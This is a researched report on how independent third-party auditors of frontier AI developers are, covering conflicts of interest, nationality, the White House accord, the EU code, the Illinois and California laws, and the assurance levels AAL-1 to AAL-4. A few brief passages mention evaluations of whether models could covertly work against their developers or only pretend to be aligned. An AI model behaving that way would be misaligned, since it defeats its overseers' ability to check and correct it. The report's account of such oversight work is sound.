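# Independence and nationality rules for third-party AI audit teams

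## What makes an AI auditor independent

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, people who do not work for the company examine its systems, practices or claims, with access to information that the public does not see. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models test those models themselves and publish some of the results. A third-party audit gives others grounds to believe those results. The people or institutions that must be able to believe the audit are its relying parties, such as a board, a customer, a regulator, or a foreign government worried about what the company is building. A relying party usually cannot repeat the auditor's work, so it has to judge the auditor instead, including whether the auditor has a reason to please the company or to serve a government with a stake in the outcome.

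The term "third-party audit" comes from older auditing practice. Raji, Xu and colleagues explain the convention in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). A company performs a first-party audit on its own products. A customer or other contracting partner performs a second-party audit, or hires someone to do it, usually to check compliance with the contract. An ostensibly independent body that takes on the job specifically performs a third-party audit. A consultant hired by the company may count as a third party but not as external oversight, because the company pays the consultant. The label therefore does little to establish independence, and one has to examine the arrangements between the auditor and the company.

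### What an audit examines and who does it

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say an auditor should check whether a company's specific claims are true, such as how much computing power a training run used, and assess its systems and practices against its own policies, regulation and good industry practice. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The evidence would include the model itself, records of training and computing use, meeting notes and staff interviews. Most outside testing falls well short of this, as they found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025.

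METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In May 2026, it published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small METR team non-public material that included the survey questions and an internal review of the report.

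The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which covered anything below 50%. Five of the 16 participants had at first given a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five individually, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. An outsider without the questionnaire could not have found some of these flaws.

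Other non-profits do similar work. SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, has been reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a later Anthropic risk report, as CNA reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has also engaged a commercial firm, Faculty, which is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues also list accounting firms, law firms and penetration testers (security specialists who break into a client's systems with permission) as potential providers.

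In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists three things an outside assessor may do: confirm the developer's findings, test its claims by different methods, or supplement its staff where they lack expertise or capacity. The third is not auditing, because the assessor is in effect an extra member of the developer's safety team. This can be very useful to the developer, but it gives a sceptical customer nothing new to rely on.

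### Independence from the developer and from governments

An auditor is independent of a developer when it can report bad news about the developer without losing anything it cares about. In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed in a public letter that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them anything that depends on the findings (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Anthropic's own conditions for outside evaluators are similar. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

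Independence from governments is separate from independence from the developer. A government may buy a developer's models, regulate the developer, or rely on it in competition with another country. If the developer is foreign, the government may fear it. An auditor whose budget or staff come from such a government can be independent of the company and still be biased for or against it.

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses donations that their employees make or direct, but it uses large amounts of free model access from developers. Its funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. If METR audited an American developer, its report might have to convince both the developer's customers and the Chinese government. The customers would have little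 reason to mind METR's British and European funding, but Chinese officials might mind it a good deal. A consultancy with no public contracts whose largest client is the developer would depend financially on that company but not on any government.

Ties to a government are not always a defect. Brundage and colleagues think government involvement is probably necessary for the most demanding audits they envisage, to provide legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. How independent of governments an auditor needs to be depends on who has to believe its report.

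### Five threats to independence

Financial auditors have had much longer than AI auditors to think about independence, and more scandals to learn from. The international code of ethics for accountants sorts threats to an auditor's judgement into five kinds: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. These overlap, and all of them can arise even when everyone involved is honest.

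Self-interest is the most obvious threat to independence, because the auditor stands to gain or lose with the client. In AI, the auditor's interest is often in shares. Brundage and colleagues observe that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies, and an engineer who left a developer with stock has a personal stake in that developer getting a clean report. Audit firms have financial stakes too. Anthropic is paying Faculty directly for its evaluation work, and The Straits Times reported that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into the effort over five years. Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

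Self-review means judging one's own earlier work. METR prototyped the idea that developers should scale their safeguards to the measured capabilities of their models, and many developers have since adopted policies that build on it. When METR assesses such a policy, it is partly assessing its own idea, which is a mild case of self-review. It would be worse if a firm designed a developer's biosecurity tests and then audited that developer's biosecurity testing.

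The advocacy threat arises when an auditor promotes the client's interests. A consultancy that recommends a developer's models to its own customers would find it awkward to report that those models are unsafe. The accountants' code mainly addresses this bias in the client's favor. In AI, the opposite bias also matters, since an alarming finding would support the public position of an evaluator that campaigns for slower development.

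Familiarity comes from long or close contact. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools, and allowed its employees to share information with them much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic compared this with the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). By working inside the company, such auditors learn things that no questionnaire would reveal, but they also come to like the people they may have to embarrass.

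Intimidation covers any pressure, including unspoken pressure. During the May 2026 review, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing, but an auditor who knows that the client can block a report may soften it in advance. METR obtained better terms in October, under which Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot block publication, and METR may publicly object to the redactions. SecureBio still needs approval to publish. CNA also reported that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers, which no publication clause can fix. An organisation whose work depends on access is under pressure because it might not be asked back.

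### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor judges without giving way to outside influence. Independence in appearance depends on what a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would conclude. Either can exist without the other. For example, an auditor who owns shares in the company might write a scrupulous report that no sceptic would accept, while one with no conflicts of interest on paper might privately hope for a job there.

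The May review is fair evidence that METR is independent in fact, since a captive auditor would probably not have called its host's evidence inadequate while the host held a veto. The evidence is limited, because METR endorsed the overall conclusion, and criticism of a survey harms a company far less than a finding that its model is dangerous. METR has had more trouble appearing independent. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Reviewers' beliefs have also raised suspicion. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials were wary of the likeliest reviewers because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to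 do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Published accounts can partly answer the complaint about METR's ties to Anthropic, but not the suspicion about beliefs.

The appearance of independence matters more when readers cannot check the evidence. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful from the published report, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced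 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish also said in the statement that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions. That may well be true, but readers outside the company have little besides METR's reputation by which to judge it.

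### Why nationality matters

The accountants' test of independence is based on how a reasonable outsider would judge the auditor. But a party that actually relies on the audit may be a government that deeply distrusts the developer's home country, and such a government will consider the auditors' nationalities.

An auditor's nationality can raise doubts about their loyalty. They could favour their own country, pass on what they see, or give in to pressure from the authorities at home. The suspicion is damaging even if the auditor would do none of these things. Citizenship is easy to check, but it is a crude guide to allegiance and doesn't show who employs someone or what they did ten years ago.

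The law may also prevent an auditor whom everyone trusts from seeing the files they need. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict foreign nationals' access to certain information, and work involving national security may require a clearance.

Auditors also need the consent of the side they inspect, since a company can decline an auditor and a state can refuse a visa. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the most demanding audits might one day verify US–China cooperation on baseline AI safety and security standards, and that the teams conducting them may need security clearances and members from several jurisdictions.

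An audit team's need for access can conflict with its need for credibility. A Chinese engineer on the team would make a clean report on an American developer far more believable in Beijing, but is also the person American law and the developer are most likely to keep away from the model. An all-American team would have access but not credibility in Beijing. Someone from a third country might do better on both counts, though less so if that country is a close ally of either side. When an American board commissions an audit of its own company for its own use, the legal restrictions still apply, but the other problems mostly don't arise.

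### Too few people

A shortage of qualified auditors makes independence harder to achieve. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combined skill at drawing out a model's capabilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. In October 2026 METR was still the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's scheme. Meanwhile, demand is rising. The Standard reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that six companies have agreed, under a voluntary White House accord, to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026.

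People who know how to build frontier models often learned at the companies that build them, which is why so many own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified auditors, while including them without safeguards creates obvious conflicts of interest.

The pool is narrow geographically too. METR and SecureBio are American, Faculty is British, and of the two government institutes, one is American and one is British. The institutions on the title page of *Frontier AI Auditing* are mostly American or British, with a few from Canada, France and Germany and none from China. One paper's list of collaborators is weak evidence of who is available, and China certainly has able engineers. But many of them work for Chinese developers, so a team that recruited them would face the same conflicts on the Chinese side.

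Independence and nationality rules can quickly shrink the pool of auditors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 people in the world could audit a frontier developer well. If half are excluded because they have a financial tie to a developer or recently worked at one, 150 remain. If the relying parties also insist on people who are neither American nor Chinese, and one in ten of them qualifies, 15 are left to cover model testing, cybersecurity, biology and computing hardware. Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators also include enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned, and quite possibly none of the 15 has that expertise.

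## What current rules require of AI auditors

No US federal law requires frontier AI developers to undergo audits. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and the EU has a code of practice that developers may sign. A few US states have passed laws, but only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor every year. These rules differ considerably on auditor independence and barely address nationality.

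### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers of control: a company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outsider to check it again, and sends all the reports to an independent committee of its board.

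Under the accord text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". This is a narrower job than the audits that Brundage and colleagues want. Because the company designs the controls, an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended.

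The accord does not define "independent". The National Law Review points out that it also sets no auditor qualifications, testing methods or duty to publish results, and that the government neither selects nor approves the auditors. The accord's published clauses don't mention nationality. A wholly foreign team would satisfy the wording, and so would a local firm the developer had used for years. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

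Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

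The December statement didn't settle what independence means. In the passages that CNA (2026) quoted, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", and the word "independent" appears only in connection with the board committee. That may be loose drafting, since the September text still stands. The minimum standards due in January concern the companies' own controls, so they are unlikely to define independence.

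### Which companies have named their auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI have named outside evaluators and linked them to the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions METR, SecureBio and Accenture, as well as early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX appear not to have named theirs.

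OpenAI has named four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have named a single organisation as its auditor for the accord.

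Some of these appointments might not meet a stricter definition of independence. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire looks more like extra staff than an auditor, although it will publish its findings. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. In their public letter of September, the researchers opposed this kind of side business.

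METR has no such partnership, but it now examines two direct competitors. Brundage and colleagues warn that when several AI companies share an auditor, each may worry that its information will reach the others. The accord would not prevent any of these appointments.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers can show they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its models for systemic risks, in addition to its own testing.

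To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant field, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. None of these conditions concerns shareholdings, payment or nationality, so a developer in the United States or China can use evaluators from its own country.

A developer may go without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already gone through the process, or if it can't find anyone qualified despite starting the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it has to allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exemption could excuse many developers. If the developer made a public call, an evaluator who applied and was turned down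 can at least say so.

The code's evaluators test models but don't have to verify that the company as a whole follows its safety policy. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, groups parts of the AI Act with the frontier AI laws of California and New York as frameworks under which developers generally assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Cooley regards independent verification as Illinois's significant addition.

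### Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of frontier developers. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require them. The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

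Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (a version from before final passage), a developer may not retain an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor but "shall not condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". The auditor must also be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

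Beyond that, the law relies on disclosure. The audit report has to list everyone who worked on it, describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and disclose any conflicts those people have. The lead auditor signs it. A firm could send someone who left the developer a month earlier, or review a safety process it had designed itself, as long as the report disclosed the conflict. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

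The audit provisions contain no nationality rule, but they could still affect foreign auditors. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may impose security protocols to protect US national security, among other things. These protocols can include limits on taking notes, review on the company's premises and confidentiality terms. The list is open-ended, so a developer might try to add a protocol that keeps a foreign team member from seeing some files.

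The parties relying on the audit won't all see the same report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, so customers see less than the auditor did. The National Law Review says state officials get the full report, but the engrossed text lets the developer redact the officials' copy too.

Industry groups fought the audit requirement. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objecting that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection has some merit, since there is no agreement yet on what an adequate frontier safety framework looks like. The Illinois audit partly avoids this problem because auditors assess whether the developer complied with the Act, which is easier to judge than whether its models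 are safe.

### Audit duties that other states dropped

California has twice come close to requiring AI audits. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2026. A draft of its successor, Senate Bill 53, delayed the requirement until 2030, but legislators removed it before the bill passed in 2025.

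The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required an annual independent audit. Published accounts disagree about whether the final law requires any audit. WTOP News reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough to fall under the law. Latham & Watkins writes that New York and California have no equivalent of the Illinois duty, and Cooley lists only assessment, disclosure and reporting duties for the amended Act. The law firms are probably right, and the news report may reflect an earlier version of the bill. Michigan legislators introduced a bill with an annual audit duty in 2025, but Illinois was the first state to enact such a duty.

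### California's rules for auditors

California instead regulates the auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and Senate Bill 813, which lets the state designate "independent verification organizations". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. An executive order of 18 September brought some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

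California's independence rules, as described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), are stricter than those of Illinois. An auditor may not take on a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. A joint business group with the developer would be much harder to defend under California's test than under the Illinois one.

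Many frontier audits may nonetheless fall outside the California rules, which cover only audits that assess controls needed to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Under the narrower definition, an audit done only to satisfy the White House accord would probably not count. It might count if the same controls also served to comply with SB 53, and a cautious auditor would register anyway.

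Developers have some reason to seek an audit in California, because it can help reduce their liability under one of the two laws, according to Mondaq. An early version of SB 813 would have had courts presume, in lawsuits over injury or damage, that a company with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Later versions dropped this presumption, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

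### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which have no legal force, to help readers tell more thorough audits from less thorough ones. Each level rules out more kinds of error and deception than the one below. Without such a scale, two developers could each announce a clean audit even if one auditor had spent three weeks querying a model and the other had spent a year reading internal records.

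An AAL-1 audit covers one system and typically takes a few weeks. The auditor queries several versions of the model from outside, sees a limited number of internal documents and relies largely on the company's statements for the rest. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between the company's policies and its paperwork, but not abilities that take skill to elicit or anything the company conceals. A single small organisation can do the work after making ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000.

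At AAL-2 the auditor spends months on the audit and bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It reruns some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. It can catch negligence and companies that report only their favourable test results. But it sees only the areas it samples, and it assumes nobody is actively deceiving it. Such an audit might cost $1 million or more. For a company just large enough to fall under the Illinois law, $1 million would be about 0.2% of annual revenue.

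Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to be accredited, observe cooling-off periods, draw revenue from varied sources and disclose the terms on which they work. An audit could satisfy the Illinois independence clause and still fail this standard, because the clause has no cooling-off period and no limit on the auditor's dependence on one client. California's 12-month bar comes closer to the standard. The accreditation requirement is harder to meet, since Brundage and colleagues were still recommending in the same paper that the field set up a scheme for frontier auditors.

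AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision. Over several years, the auditors have full access to the models, can examine anything that worries them, and review major decisions as the company makes them. They should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, if the records of computing use are good enough. Several accredited auditors take part, and someone other than the developer pays them. An oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. METR's team inside Anthropic already meets the payment condition, but one team can't meet the requirements for several auditors and an oversight body.

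Even an AAL-3 audit could miss tampered hardware, or a deception in which several parties colluded. Brundage and colleagues accept that, when the stakes are very high, someone who believes the company would take any opportunity to cheat would not rely on such an audit. They designed AAL-4 for such people and took its standard of proof from arms control treaty verification. Multiple independently selected teams, with no shared dependencies, would make unannounced inspections and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. They would aim to detect deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs. Completely new methods of evasion could still succeed.

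An AAL-4 audit also "may require multi-jurisdictional representation and security clearances". One person may struggle to meet both conditions, because states mostly grant clearances to their own citizens.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that AAL-3 and AAL-4, the top two levels, would each cost several million dollars a year. That looks low for AAL-4, which needs several separate teams and verification technology that isn't ready. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

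### Matching the auditor to the relying party

A developer can satisfy the accord or the EU code by using an auditor whom some relying parties would never believe. In the table below, the rows for the Illinois attorney general and the European AI Office give the existing rules. The other rows are judgements that draw on the assurance levels.

| Relying party | Suitable audit | Independence from the developer | Independence from governments |
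|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own board | AAL-1 or AAL-2 | Disclosed conflicts; the auditor reports to independent directors as well as to management | Seldom matters |
| A business customer or insurer | AAL-2 | No shares in the developer or large side contracts with it; cooling-off periods; disclosed terms | Matters little, unless the customer is a foreign public body |
| The Illinois attorney general | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | No financial interest in either direction; no payment that depends on results; disclosed conflicts | No rule |
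| The European AI Office | External evaluation under the code of practice | "Independent", with tests of expertise, security and confidentiality but none of ownership or payment | No nationality condition |
| A domestic regulator that suspects concealment | AAL-3 | Several auditors, paid by someone other than the developer, under an oversight body | The auditors should not depend on agencies that buy the developer's models |
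| A rival government | AAL-4, once feasible | As for AAL-3, with separately chosen teams that share no dependencies | Auditors from several countries, whom the developer's home government does not control |

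## Screening firms and people for conflicts of interest

Before a firm accepts an audit, someone has to find out what ties the firm and its staff have to the developer, and decide which ties are disqualifying. AI evaluators wrote a short voluntary standard for this, AEF-1, in 2025. The US rules for auditors of listed companies are older, stricter and legally binding. They don't apply to AI audits, but an AI audit firm can borrow them.

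### AEF-1 and the rules for financial auditors

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations of AI. Staff of METR, SecureBio and AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) were among the speakers at the forum's launch (Transluce, *AI Evaluator Forum*). Much of the standard concerns working conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator needs enough access to the model, enough time and computing power, and control over its own methods and conclusions.

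AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on an evaluation's results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. It is strictest about equity. Anyone who directly holds equity in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should recuse themselves from the evaluation, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

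SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses in every public report whether the company paid. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide unfavourable results. That principle is in tension with SecureBio's work for Anthropic, because Anthropic has to approve publication.

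Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines the financial, employment and business relationships that compromise the independence of a listed company's auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, added a one-year cooling-off period and compulsory rotation of the partners in charge. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which requires firms to check for conflicts regularly. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), before taking on a client and every year afterwards, a firm must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably be thought to affect its independence, discuss the possible effects, and affirm that it is independent.

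AEF-1 deals with most conflicts through disclosure, but the financial rules often don't accept disclosure as a remedy. Under the PCAOB's *EI 1000, Integrity and Objectivity*, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, a firm can often continue despite a conflict if it believes it can stay objective and the client's audit committee approves. However, if the firm has broken an independence rule, neither disclosure nor approval remedies the violation.

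### How much of the firm's income comes from one client

A firm that earns much of its income from one developer has a reason not to upset it. Accountants measure this dependence as the share of a firm's annual fees that come from one client, including fees for consulting as well as auditing. The usual benchmark is 10% or 15%, according to Brundage and colleagues, who cite the international code of ethics for accountants and the UK's ethical standard for auditors.

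Under the international code, if a client of public importance, such as a bank or listed company, provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, an outside accountant should normally review the audit before the firm signs it. After five such years, the firm usually has to resign. The UK standard is stricter and bars a firm from auditing a listed client that would regularly provide more than 10% of its fees, or an unlisted client that would regularly provide more than 15%.

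Auditors can meet these benchmarks only if they have many clients. A firm that audits only frontier developers, and earns the same from each, needs seven of them to stay within 15% and ten to stay within 10%. Only six companies have signed the White House accord, so a firm that audited all six for equal fees would still get 16.7% of its income from each.

For this reason, Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher threshold. They also note that a firm could stay under the existing thresholds by working for other AI companies or doing other kinds of work. A higher threshold would let more firms qualify, but it wouldn't make any of them less dependent on their clients. Under a 30% limit, a firm could have only four equal clients and would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

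The benchmarks are also of little use for very large firms. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, which was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was a huge client for the partners and office that served it. A consultancy the size of Accenture could take $200 million a year from one developer and stay below 1% of its revenue, so a screener should also ask how much the lead auditor's office and bonus depend on the client.

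A non-profit that charges no fees passes any such test, even if it depends on a developer in other ways. METR, for example, uses its free model access for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Adan and colleagues suggest asking who can withdraw such gifts. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a provider's free credits as only partly under its control, because the provider may be able to stop them. A screener could ask which of the firm's projects would end if the developer withdrew its support.

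### Other services, investors and donors

More than half of what Enron paid Andersen in 2000 was for services other than the audit. Sarbanes-Oxley now bars auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and running internal audit. An auditor who sells these services may end up reviewing its own work, and may be lenient with the client to protect a contract more profitable than the audit.

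*Key Institutional Considerations* applies the same reasoning to AI and says evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Under that rule, a firm that fixes a developer's weaknesses could not also audit that developer. The drawback is that whoever found a flaw often knows best how to fix it. With so few frontier developers, a firm would also have to decide early which to audit and which to advise.

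Rule 2-01 goes further and bars most direct business relationships between auditor and client, except when the auditor buys the client's products in the ordinary course of business. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would almost certainly breach that rule if it applied to AI audits. Accenture could still easily pass the fee test, so a screener needs both tests.

The screener must then check who owns or funds the firm. The Illinois ban on financial interests between auditor and developer does not cover investors they share. Suppose a venture fund owns a tenth of an audit start-up and a much more valuable stake in a developer. Neither company owns any of the other, but the fund would lose far more from a damaging report than it could make from the start-up. A large donor to a non-profit evaluator may be in the same position. The firm should therefore list its main investors and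 donors, find out what they hold in developers, and state whether any of them can appoint its directors or withdraw funding.

### Shares, options and family

Once the firm has passed, the screener checks each person who will work on the audit. Under the PCAOB's *ET Section 100*, independence is impaired if someone covered by the rule has, or is committed to acquire, any direct financial interest in the client, even a single share or an option. An indirect interest impairs independence only if it is material.

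Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier developers are in the stock indices that ordinary funds track, so an auditor may own a little of Google or Nvidia through a pension. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so an auditor of Anthropic who holds Google shares has an indirect interest in Anthropic. Such a small holding would rarely sway an auditor, and the sensible course is to disclose it.

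Auditors can't always sell direct holdings, because shares in a private company may have no buyer until the company arranges a sale. This gives the developer some influence over a former employee's wealth. Exit terms can matter too. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and warned them that they could lose vested equity if they refused. It dropped the practice after press reports. A screener should ask to see any exit agreement, because an auditor must be free to criticise the company.

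Equity in a rival developer is easier to overlook than equity in the client. AEF-1's recusal rule covers shares in "the evaluated company", and the financial rules also mainly cover holdings in the client. But someone with $2 million of stock in one developer could gain from a damning report on its closest competitor. The simplest remedy is to ask about holdings in every frontier developer and treat a large stake in a rival like a stake in the client.

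Rule 2-01 treats investments held by an auditor's spouse or dependants as the auditor's own. It also covers a wider circle of relatives, including parents, siblings and adult children, who have jobs at the client with influence over its accounts. For AI, the equivalent jobs would include running safety testing or deciding when to release a model. Frontier developers generally pay staff partly in equity, so an evaluator married to one of their engineers would usually have to stand aside under AEF-1, whatever the engineer works on.

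### Past and future jobs

Rule 2-01 bars people who leave a client to join its auditor from helping to audit any period in which they worked for the client. California's fixed 12-month bar for AI auditors is easier to check but fits AI less well, because a training pipeline may still be in use after 12 months, when its designer would be free to audit it. The screener should therefore ask what each person built or approved, as well as when they left.

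Under the Sarbanes-Oxley cooling-off rule, an audit firm may not audit a company if someone who worked on that company's audit becomes its chief executive, chief financial officer or similar within a year. Because the penalty falls on the firm, its managers have a reason to watch where their staff go. The rule applies only to senior posts connected with the accounts, so an AI version would need its own list, perhaps including the heads of safety, security and research.

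Charnock and colleagues would let such a ban also cover the developer's competitors. This makes sense, since an evaluator may hope to work for any of several frontier companies, but it could shut auditors out of most of the best jobs in their field. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies already makes it harder for METR to recruit. A long ban would make recruiting harder still. The international accountants' code has a much less restrictive rule that AI audit firms could adopt at once, which requires members of an audit team to tell their firm when they begin negotiating a job with the client.

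### Rotation and shared beliefs

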